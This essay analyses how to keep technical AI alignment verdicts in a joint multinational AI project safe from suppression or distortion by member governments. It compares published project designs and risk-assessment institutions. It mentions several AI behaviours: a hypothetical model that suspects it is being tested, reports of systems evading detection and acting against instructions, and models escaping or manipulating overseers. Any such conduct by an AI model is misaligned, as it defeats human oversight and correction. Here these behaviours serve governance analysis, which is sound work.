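# Protecting technical safety verdicts from pressure by member states

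## The problem: who decides that an AI system is safe enough

In a joint AI project, several governments would fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. No such project exists yet, although researchers have published designs for one. A joint project would need assessors to test each new model and judge whether the next step is safe, and a council of member states with power over what happens next. If the assessors and the council disagree, the states may have their own reasons to set the safety judgement aside.

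Suppose six governments run a project like this and have just trained a model far better at research and hacking than their last one. The next step is to connect it to the project's own research computers. The assessors have run a thousand trials in a sealed test environment. The model stayed within its limits in every trial, but it often wrote in its reasoning that the setting was probably a test. The assessors report that they cannot show that the model will stay under control once connected, though they do not claim that it will escape.

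The governments want the model anyway. One government's defence ministry wants to use it to find vulnerabilities in an adversary's networks. A second government has promised its industry access by autumn. A third believes that a rival outside the project is four months behind, and a fourth has no strong view on AI but needs the first government's support in a trade dispute. Each could accept the assessors' verdict and still want the model now if it thought waiting would do it more harm than going ahead.

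### Findings and decisions

A *technical body* is a group of experts or a secretariat that answers factual questions, such as how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Its answer is a *finding*, or *verdict*. A *political body* is a council, board or commission, answerable to states, that decides how to respond to a finding. Its *decision* may be to proceed, stop, sanction someone or ignore the finding. An *alignment verdict* is a finding on whether an AI system follows its overseers' aims and limits reliably enough for the next step.

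Whether a model works "well enough for the next step" depends on what that step is. A model may be reliable enough for a sealed laboratory but not nearly reliable enough to run a power grid. Somebody has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and engineering alone cannot settle that. If the assessors choose the level themselves, a government can fairly complain that they have made a political decision. But a council that chooses it after seeing the results can pick a level that the model already meets.

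An *override* is an open decision that goes against a finding. It is not always wrong. Governments facing a war might accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and assessors have no mandate to take the war into account. An override leaves the finding intact. The other members know what the assessors concluded and which states voted against it, so they can object, leave, or reopen the matter when new evidence arrives.

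The other route is to interfere with the finding before it reaches the council. *Suppression* means preventing a finding from being made, completed or known. A government can also get the text changed while the assessors' names stay on it. Either way, the remaining members vote on false information and have no specific event to object to. Most of the steps involved have innocent explanations, such as budget cuts or routine editing, and secrecy rules may forbid the few people who know the truth to speak. Even once somebody notices, correction is slow because the project must first establish what the honest finding would have been. That may require the original logs, the original assessors and renewed access to the model. Meanwhile, the assessors of the next model may have used the false result as their baseline.

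A member state has a motive to press for a favourable safety verdict when, by its own estimate, it does better if the project proceeds. Let *p* be the probability that control fails if the project proceeds, *g* what the member gains if control holds, and *h* what it loses if control fails. The member does better by proceeding when (1 − *p*)*g* > *ph*, or *p* < *g*/(*g* + *h*). A cautious member whose gain is a tenth of its possible loss will proceed at any risk below about 9 per cent. A member that fears a rival also counts the avoided defeat as a gain. If that doubles *g*, its limit rises to about 17 per cent.

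Suppose the assessors put *p* at 12 per cent. The fearful member wants to go ahead, the cautious ones do not, and if the cautious ones have enough votes the proposal fails. Had the report put the risk at 5 per cent, all of them would have voted yes. These numbers are invented and no cabinet reasons this neatly, but the incentive does not depend on the exact numbers. A state gains most from corrupting a finding when it would lose an honest vote. A voting rule that makes overrides harder, if adopted alone, therefore increases the pressure on the assessors. No member's *h* includes harm to countries outside the project.

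Governments can apply that pressure at seven points.

| Point | What a government might do | What other members would see |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Argue for an easier test or a lower pass mark | A technical disagreement |
| The people | Nominate loyal assessors; block the renewal of independent ones | Routine personnel business |
| The resources | Cut money, computing time or access to the model | A budget line or a delay |
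| The evidence | Classify or withhold logs and incident records | Nothing, unless they know what is missing |
| The wording | Turn "we cannot show control" into "we found no loss of control" | A smoother report |
| The vote | Vote to proceed, or keep postponing the item | A recorded vote, or an empty agenda |
| Withdrawal | Leave, taking staff, chips or a copy of the model | A departure |

The first five come before the council votes on anything, and motive is hardest to prove in them. In a recent case of pressure on access, the US asked for models to be withheld from British testers, and a government can nearly always give a security reason for such a request.

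### Why an alignment verdict is so exposed

Technical bodies in many fields face political pressure. An alignment verdict is vulnerable to it for several reasons, the first being that there is no agreed test. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and keep them safe. He also called for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's summary of the briefing, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without such standards, governments have no shared way to tell whether evidence is strong. A government that dislikes a result can then attack the method, often with a respectable scientific argument.

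The evidence is also probabilistic, so the assessors' thousand clean trials prove less than they seem to. If the trials are independent and none fails, the highest failure rate *r* compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *r*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives about 3 in 1,000. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could therefore break its limits 3,000 times a day without contradicting the test. An honest author could report either that the model never broke a limit in a thousand trials or that the trials cannot exclude one breach in every 330 or so tasks, and a government that wants to proceed need only favour the first wording.

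Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same Security Council meeting that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, Xinhua reported. A clean test record from such a system could mean that it behaved well or that it hid its bad behaviour, and more trials of the same kind would not show which.

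Secrecy rules out the usual remedy of having someone else repeat the work. Member states would probably treat a joint project's most capable models as military assets, so few outsiders could examine them. Governments already treat AI this way. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips on national security grounds, and China has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

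The gains from proceeding are large but shrink with delay. The newest US controls stop Chinese companies from renting high-end AI chips remotely in third countries, and Anews relayed reports that the controls have slowed the development of some Chinese models. Governments therefore already accept diplomatic strain to set a rival back. A negative verdict would delay the project's own members, so a government in a race may see the assessors as helping its rival.

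Finally, the harm may be irreversible. A regulator who wrongly approves a medicine can withdraw it, and the injuries that expose the mistake also discredit whoever hid the evidence. But if an AI system escapes control and copies itself to machines that nobody can trace, the project may not get a second chance. When assessors do stop a dangerous model, people notice the harm done by the delay but not the disaster it prevented, so over several rounds careful assessors can come to look like alarmists.

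However, a state that hides the danger of an AI system may be among the first to suffer from it, unlike a state that deceives a weapons inspector, which may benefit from the weapon. A large *h* lowers the risk that a member will accept, and probably makes governments that believe in the danger want honest findings. But a government that privately puts *p* near zero will see those findings only as an obstacle. Shared danger helps least in a race, when assessors face the most pressure, because a government that expects its rival to build an equally dangerous system anyway expects the harm however it votes.

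### Where governments stand in December 2026

No international body today has the authority to deliver an alignment verdict that governments must act on, and the United States opposes moves towards one. In his September speech to the United Nations, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the same week, The Irish Times reported, Trump explained why he did not want deeper cooperation with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He repeated his opposition in November at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.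 ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's preferred term for AI.)

Many other governments want the reverse. On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Alexander Stubb of Finland initiated the call. The leaders asked for mandatory, independent safety testing before deployment and international reporting of incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as The Irish Times quoted the call. That wording covers the point at which a finding passes to a political body, but it doesn't require the states to act once they have convened.

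China did not sign, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework" at an early date. Beijing therefore does not object to international oversight in itself, though requiring consensus would let any participant block a rule it disliked. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, raising the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, along with an institution for common technical standards.

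On 13 October, around 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, made a narrower proposal for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), relaying Reuters, lists their demands: models cut off from external networks at first, independent oversight, and a registry of serious security incidents that should eventually become public. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments by industry are not enough, a month after six US companies had signed a White House accord with no formal enforcement mechanism. Their proposal deals with whether a system can be contained. An alignment verdict must also judge whether the system would try to escape, which is harder. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology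 commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue AI systems.

At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that he wants the framework by next year, backed by independent and credible oversight. Among other elements, he proposed coordinated approaches to testing and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. So far he has only invited states to negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December.

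The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit they then agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a further round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Of these steps, that exchange comes closest to work on a shared test, but it would not oblige either government to accept the other's results. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither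 side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, VOA noted, so other governments have no text they can use to hold either leader to it.

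The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had chaired the first session of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and that the two governments were preparing the next, set for 27 November, within their trade consultations. In early December it was still unconfirmed whether that session had taken place. Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, either government could bargain over a safety question alongside tariffs and chips. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry accused countries that abuse export controls of creating a "technological iron curtain".

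## What published plans for a joint AI project do with a negative verdict

Researchers have published several designs for joint or centralised AI projects. The designs differ in who could go ahead despite a negative safety finding, and in one of them nobody is responsible for making a finding. Each can be tested against the verdict from the opening example, that the assessors cannot show the model will stay under control once it has access to the project's research computers.

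In the work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight allies would found the project, hire one or more AI companies to build the models, and ban frontier training outside it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs safeguards for a project that the US government would run alone.

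*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt frontier AI development, possibly for decades. It would not create a joint project, but it gives a technical body real powers and lets two governments overrule it.

Other proposals borrow the name of CERN, the European physics laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the name, for anything from an institute that tests models to a joint effort to build them. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a European institution for trustworthy AI that might one day work on the most advanced systems. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*,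 from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, would allow very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory.

| Plan | Who would make the finding | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nobody named | The US alone on further training; the US with allies on deployment |
| US–China halt | A technical body under a two-state council | Either state, if the finding calls for a new restriction; only both together, if it supports an existing one |
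| US national project | A risk-monitoring team, reporting to an expert board | The expert board, by supermajority |
| European "CERN for AI" | Two expert boards | The member countries |
| Framework convention | A scientific commission | Probably the political council |

### Who would make the finding

MacAskill's draft treaty counts a model as safe only after extensive testing to minimise the risk of losing control of it, but doesn't say who should do the testing. It mentions an expert committee only once, to decide if necessary whether the project has reached AGI. That decision would be about capability rather than safety, since a model could meet the definition of AGI whether or not it would try to escape human control. If the project had no assessors of its own, the company that built the model would probably test it, and would then be reporting on its own product to its main customer.

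The treaty would also commit the project to a "responsible scaling policy", rules that tie each rise in capability to stronger safeguards. Adopting it would take two thirds of the votes. The policy could create independent assessors and oblige the project to stop when they report a problem, so much of the plan's safety depends on a document that nobody has written. But Anthropic's scaling policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse noted, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it, and governments that fear a rival would have reason to ask for the same clause in the project's policy.

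Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, in much more detail, a risk-monitoring team that would work at each major stage of a model's development. It would estimate the probability of every serious outcome that might follow from the next step, including loss of control, and forecast the risk several steps ahead. The team would have no other duties, because she thinks geopolitical worries could otherwise distort its estimates. A separate audit team would look for holes in the project's safety methods, including models that only appear to behave well during testing. She admits that no established method exists for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts' estimates vary enormously. A government that disliked the team's estimate could therefore easily find a qualified expert to dispute it.

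In the European plan, one board would oversee the institution's mission and another would oversee scaling and deployment. A verdict on a particular model would presumably come from the second. Both boards would guide the institution, but CFG writes that "ultimate control would remain with member countries". The think tank wants the boards to give public feedback, which would make it harder for governments to quietly ignore them.

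The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* similarly separates a commission that gives scientific advice from a council that takes the key political decisions. It would sort AI systems into tiers by risk. The joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, but nobody could develop a system that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. A negative verdict would be a reason to move a model from the very high-risk tier to the extreme-risk tier. Whoever assigns the tiers would therefore decide whether the verdict stops development, and a government could accept the verdict in full while arguing that the risk was only very high.

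### Training, internal use and release

Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Forethought proposes that "major decisions" need two thirds of the votes. The main text, but not the draft treaty, also requires the support of two thirds of the founding members. The treaty's list of major decisions covers constraining the values and rules that developers train into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and choosing the company to build it.

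The list does not include further training. It is open-ended, so an ally could argue that a dangerous training run belongs on it, but the draft names nobody to decide. If the assessors warned that more training could make the model uncontrollable, the United States could continue training with its own votes unless the scaling policy forbade it.

It is less clear whether Washington could connect the model to the research computers without support from other members. It could if "deploy" means only release to customers, but not if the word includes use inside the project. This matters because a model can do great harm before anyone outside the project uses it. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a capable model might copy itself out of the project's computers, manipulate its overseers or speed up AI research faster than they can follow, in some cases before its training has finished.

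The allies would have little recourse if the United States broke the scaling policy. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision that takes two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it with its 52 per cent, although the same threshold would keep it from deploying a model without allied support. Short of leaving the project, the allies could use the kill switches that Forethought would give every founder's leaders.

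The plan does more to weaken the motive for an override than to prevent one. Its members would be well ahead of any competitor, and outside countries that gave up frontier training would receive a share of the profits and access to the models. Forethought wants this near-monopoly partly because it would give the project time to slow down, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. By the previous section's arithmetic, a member that no longer fears a rival gains less by proceeding and so accepts less risk. This probably protects verdicts more than raising the voting threshold by a few percentage points would. But it depends on China either joining or staying far behind, and it fails if a rival catches up, which is when members would be most tempted to ignore the assessors.

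A companion proposal, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), comes closer to an automatic stop. Once AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties. The trigger would again be a finding on capability, which is easier to test for than alignment. However, the pause would end after a month even if the assessors still had the same doubts.

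### Two vetoes and a ban

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations in training. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times as many. The researchers would have preferred to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Two hostile governments can also check a count of operations, whereas they could argue about an alignment verdict for years. The model in the example would almost certainly be illegal under this agreement, and no assessor would have to judge its intentions.

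Findings matter more below the limit. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. If monitoring later revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body could order a pause until it considered the run safe. But the two governments would also form the Executive Council, and each could veto any decision of the technical body. The article granting the veto does not require them to give reasons. Either government could therefore prevent a run from starting or cancel an order to pause one.

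The technical body might also find that the limit had become too high because better methods had made smaller runs dangerous. Its Director-General could then lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and a single refusal would block approval. By then, the states that want the higher limit back would have had a month to prepare their case, even though the evidence might not have changed.

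The same vetoes protect the existing ban. A government that wanted to loosen the limits would need the other's consent, and if they disagreed the limits would stay as they were. Scher and colleagues present this as a defence against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It is a good defence because a veto preserves whatever is already in force, and under the ban development is already stopped. The effect of a veto therefore depends on the *default rule*, meaning what happens if the political body takes no decision. In a joint project where training continues until the council votes to end it, the same veto would let one government block a halt.

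Even a ban that nobody can loosen may weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after two years what had taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, which is three times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. The agreement would restrict research into better training methods to prevent this. To the extent that the restrictions failed, the limit would have to be lowered repeatedly to hold the danger constant. Either government could veto each reduction, so the ban could weaken without a vote to loosen it.

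A negative verdict would be harder to suppress than to override, at least between the two leading states, because the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both of them. It would test permitted models itself, and its Director-General could give detailed results to other members or to the public if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Read literally, the veto covers this decision too. A government could use it to block an announced publication but could not undo one that had already happened.

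### An expert board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The technical teams would have to present a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They would have to do this before a model's main training, after it, before any internal use and before each extension of the model's access to systems, data or computing power. A board of technical experts would then have to approve the step by a supermajority vote. If the teams could not make the case, the project would not proceed, even if the reason was that the science did not yet allow it.

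Under this rule, the verdict in the example is enough to stop the project. The assessors only have to say that nobody has shown the model won't escape, without predicting that it will, and a government that wants to continue cannot win by pointing to the uncertainty. She also proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. The President could also order a halt, but the board would make the final decision to resume.

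She expects the board to refuse often. Developers could not yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. An Act of Congress would make the board's refusals binding, and she proposes no power for the President to overrule them. A determined government could get around the board only by changing the law or by appointing more agreeable members when seats fell vacant.

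The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for civilian reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse wants similar power over a technology that governments would treat more like nuclear weapons, and American precedents suggest that this is a lot to ask. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities, can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. In 1945, four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the President on nuclear matters, but they were not full members. Her proposal is possible, but in these cases the United States gave experts the last word only on civilian reactors, where less was at stake for national security.

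Her voting rules also leave a gap. She suggests simple majorities for lower-risk and reversible decisions, such as approving new evaluation techniques. A majority too small to pass a dangerous model could first approve an easier test, then present the model's result on it as new evidence. Members who objected could still vote against the model, but they would be arguing against a method their own board had endorsed. Changing a test should probably require at least as many votes as passing a model.

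The board would also set the acceptable level of risk, which is partly a political choice. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to limit the board to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others, partly to avoid giving a few experts too much power. She concedes that there is no clear line between the two. Fear of an adversary could lead the experts themselves to tolerate more risk without realizing it.

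### When several governments appoint the board

Transferring this board to a joint project would require a treaty. Congress can bind American agencies by statute and oblige them to open their data centres to the board, but each government in a joint project would have to accept that people appointed by others could stop its most important programme. The country that hosted the computers would still control the buildings, the power supply and most of the staff.

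Appointments would also be more contentious. The weapons facilities board has up to five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A joint project would need different safeguards, because it has no common senate and its main divisions are between countries. It would also lack an agreed definition of an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that published machine learning researchers tend to give lower risk estimates than people who work directly on safety, and that most of the 111 AI experts in one survey had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. A government could therefore influence the verdict without threatening or instructing anyone, by appointing a distinguished scientist who sincerely believed the danger to be small.

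A supermajority rule would also work differently if board members followed their governments. Approval would then depend on the strength of a coalition, rather than on whether the evidence persuaded nearly all of a group of independent experts. In the opening example, four of the six governments had motives to approve the model or to trade their support. If each government appointed one member and approval took two thirds, those four would be enough. Three governments could also hold up a safe model to extract a concession on trade, and after a few such episodes the others would have a defensible reason to demand an override.

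The arrangement would still have one advantage over a national project. A president who wants a model badly enough may eventually get a sympathetic board, but several governments with different interests are less likely to want the same wrong verdict. This helps only if the cautious governments have enough seats to block approval and can see the evidence for themselves.

### Why the designers leave states in control

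Forethought's plan would give other countries influence over only a few decisions, mainly for the sake of feasibility. It assumes that a joint project must serve American interests, and be seen to, because the United States could otherwise build AGI alone. Forethought thinks this limited influence would secure most of the benefits while sparing the project bureaucracy. The plan treats bureaucracy as a safety concern because a slow or incompetent project could fall behind its competitors or lose control of its AI. The US government's current hostility to international oversight makes the feasibility concern hard to dismiss.

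According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes in the satellite consortium but needed some allied support for fourteen kinds of important decision. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellite equipment, the support required fell if members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision for ever. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. If applied to a safety verdict, the 60-day rule would reward a government for waiting. An objection strong enough to block approval on the first day would be too weak two months later, even with no new evidence that the model was safe.

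Intelsat's members also accepted American dominance as temporary, and later capped the US share at 40 per cent. MacAskill also proposes temporary arrangements, with permanent ones to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The delay did little harm for satellites, but the most dangerous verdicts in an AI project may well come before or soon after AGI, while the interim rules still apply.

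Scher and colleagues also base their argument on power. They argue that the strongest states will join only an agreement that suits their security and economic interests, and that an agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments have to consent to a change. This fairly describes how the United States and China would negotiate. It also means that either of the two governments with the most to gain from advanced AI could cancel a new restriction.

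Legitimacy is the other reason. Companies could buy shares in MacAskill's project but not vote, because he thinks government control would be more legitimate. CFG also builds its institution around democratic accountability. It estimates that the institution would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, and the governments that supplied much of that money would expect a say in how it was spent. A board of experts that could halt such a project would not answer to voters, who might reasonably ask who had chosen its members.

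These are good reasons for letting states make the final decision, but weaker reasons for letting them control the safety finding too. If MacAskill's plan added independent assessors, the United States would keep all its votes and could still openly override the assessors.

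## Separating the finding from the decision

American regulators of toxic chemicals faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Their decisions on substances such as saccharin and asbestos provoked bitter disputes, and critics attacked the risk estimates as well as the rules. Congress asked for a study of whether the people who estimate a risk should work separately from those who regulate it. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually known as the Red Book.

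### One organisation or two

The Red Book defines *risk assessment* as using factual evidence to describe how a hazard affects people's health. *Risk management* means deciding among possible policies, taking account of the assessment's findings along with engineering data and social, economic and political concerns. A full assessment covers whether a chemical causes a particular harm, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, how much of the chemical reaches people, and how large and how uncertain the overall risk is. An alignment assessment could take the same steps, examining the model's access to computers and data instead of people's exposure to a chemical.

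The Red Book committee didn't think evidence alone could complete these steps. Toxicologists may know only what a high dose does, for example, and must choose a mathematical model to infer the effect of a low one. The committee called such choices *risk assessment policy*. It recommended uniform guidelines that would settle these choices in advance but let assessors depart from the guidelines for scientific reasons. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) explained that without such a policy, the choices would be left to individual assessors or influenced by managers who wanted a particular outcome.

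The committee asked agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. The main difficulty was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, and a new office would not give them more data. A separate body would also respond more slowly to regulators' needs and disrupt useful communication between assessors and regulators. The committee compared arrangements at four federal agencies and found that none had a clear advantage. It preferred written assessments that explained their assumptions, with independent scientific review of the major ones.

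A joint AI project would also be short of data, and assessors who lost contact with the developers could test for the wrong things. But the agencies in the study all belonged to one government, while the risk managers in a joint project would be states with competing interests. The committee also relied on outside review, which secrecy would make much harder. The case for a separate organisation is therefore stronger for a joint project than it was for chemical regulation in the United States.

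The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment". It set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give independent scientific opinions, while the EU institutions and member states make the decisions. They must take EFSA's opinions into account, but they may also weigh other legitimate factors, which according to the preamble include economic, ethical and environmental ones. A government that wants to reject an opinion therefore has lawful grounds to do so without disputing the science.

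Several of the regulation's smaller rules would suit a joint AI project. EFSA can issue an opinion on its own initiative, so nobody can prevent a finding by not asking for one. It can refuse to re-examine a question if there is no new science, so a government can't keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. Its scientific panels decide by majority and record minority opinions. European Commission officials may attend their meetings and, if invited, clarify a point, but they "shall not seek to influence discussions". This rule is hard to enforce, since an official's presence alone may influence the panel.

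### Value judgments inside the finding

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the two jobs cleanly. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, meaning the risk of error in reasoning from limited evidence.

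The verdict in the opening example contains a judgment of this kind, because "we cannot show that the model will stay under control" depends on what counts as showing it. The opening section's upper limit of 3 failures in 1,000 assumed 95 per cent confidence, and at 99 per cent it rises to 4.6 in 1,000. The trial results don't determine which level to use, and an assessor who dreads giving false reassurance will choose the higher one.

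Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide how to act. Suppose tests make it likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. If the scientist only declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of these uses.

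This suits an alignment verdict well, since assessors could give a separate probability for each use of a model. But unlike Jeffrey's doctor and vet, who can decide separately, members of a joint project must make one decision about one model, so they would still have to vote on how much risk to accept.

Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 per cent. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept even that, but he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for science advisers on practical grounds, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An assessor who believes that the risk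 is between 1 and 8 per cent, but whose report has room for only one number, has to decide whether to risk overstating or understating it.

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that values also enter earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. In one of her cases (described in *Douglas on choices and values in science*), three groups examined liver slides from the same rats, which had received dioxin for two years. The groups reached different results because they used different standards for what counted as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard avoids false alarms but misses real cancers, so it can make dioxin look less dangerous.

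Assessors of an AI model would read transcripts instead of slides. Suppose that in four of the thousand trials the model looked up a password it didn't need but didn't use it. If an assessor counts only completed breaches, there are none, and the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate stays at 3 in 1,000. If the assessor also counts the four lookups as failures, the limit rises to about 9 in 1,000. Either count could come from an honest reading, but a probability calculated from it wouldn't show which events the assessor had chosen to count.

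Douglas's objection is the hardest to answer. She concluded in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, that the regulatory process must change to accommodate value-laden science. The Red Book had already accepted part of this point by giving value-laden choices a name and asking for guidelines on them. A joint project could similarly define a breach and choose a confidence level before anyone sees the model's results. States could reasonably have a say at that stage, but a government that changes the definition of a breach after the results are in is changing the finding.

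### Two limits for one estimate

Even with a perfect risk estimate, states could still disagree about whether to proceed. By the opening section's rule, a member does better by proceeding when *p*, the risk that control fails, is below *g*/(*g* + *h*), where *g* is the value it places on the gain and *h* is the size it assigns to the loss. Suppose the assessors put *p* at 2 per cent. State A values the gain at 1 and the loss at 99, so its limit is 1 per cent and it votes to stop. State B agrees about the loss but fears a rival and values the gain at 4, so its limit is 4/103, or about 3.9 per cent, and it votes to proceed. The expected value of proceeding is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1 for A and 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 99 = +1.94 for B.

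Both states understand the model and accept the same estimate. They disagree about how much success is worth, which is a proper question for governments. B may argue openly for a higher limit and send the assessors any evidence they have missed. It must not get them to write 0.9 per cent, even though that figure would win A's vote.

The states should argue about the limit before the test, when none of them knows which limit will give it the result it wants. Once B knows that *p* is 2 per cent, it can calculate that any gain above 0.02 × 99/0.98, or about 2.02, justifies proceeding, and then claim such a gain. Nuclear regulation already uses limits of this kind. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American reactor designers must show that large-scale core meltdowns are expected less than once in 10,000 years. If a government sincerely values speed more after a rival's breakthrough, it can ask the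 council to raise the limit in a recorded vote.

The calculation so far applies only if waiting is safe. Suppose instead that if A waits, there is a probability *q* that a rival's system causes the same catastrophe, and that proceeding would remove this danger. The limit then becomes (*g* + *qh*)/(*g* + *h*). If *q* is 2 per cent, A's limit rises from 1 per cent to almost 3 per cent, and A votes to proceed even though it values the gain no more than before.

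Unlike *g*, *q* is a factual estimate, and most of the evidence for it would come from the members' intelligence services. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate geopolitics division track adversaries' progress, which would help keep *q* out of the assessors' work on *p*. But *q* needs protection too, because a government could get a dangerous model approved by exaggerating the danger from a rival.

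### When nobody knows the probability

Separating the estimate from the limit works less well when the assessors have little evidence. Suppose five assessors put *p* at 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, so B would proceed. The mean is about 5.5 per cent, at which even B would stop. A council that trusts all five equally should use the mean, because expected value depends on the average probability. However, the mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, without which it falls to 1.9 per cent. A government could therefore reverse the result by choosing the averaging method or replacing one assessor, without changing the evidence.

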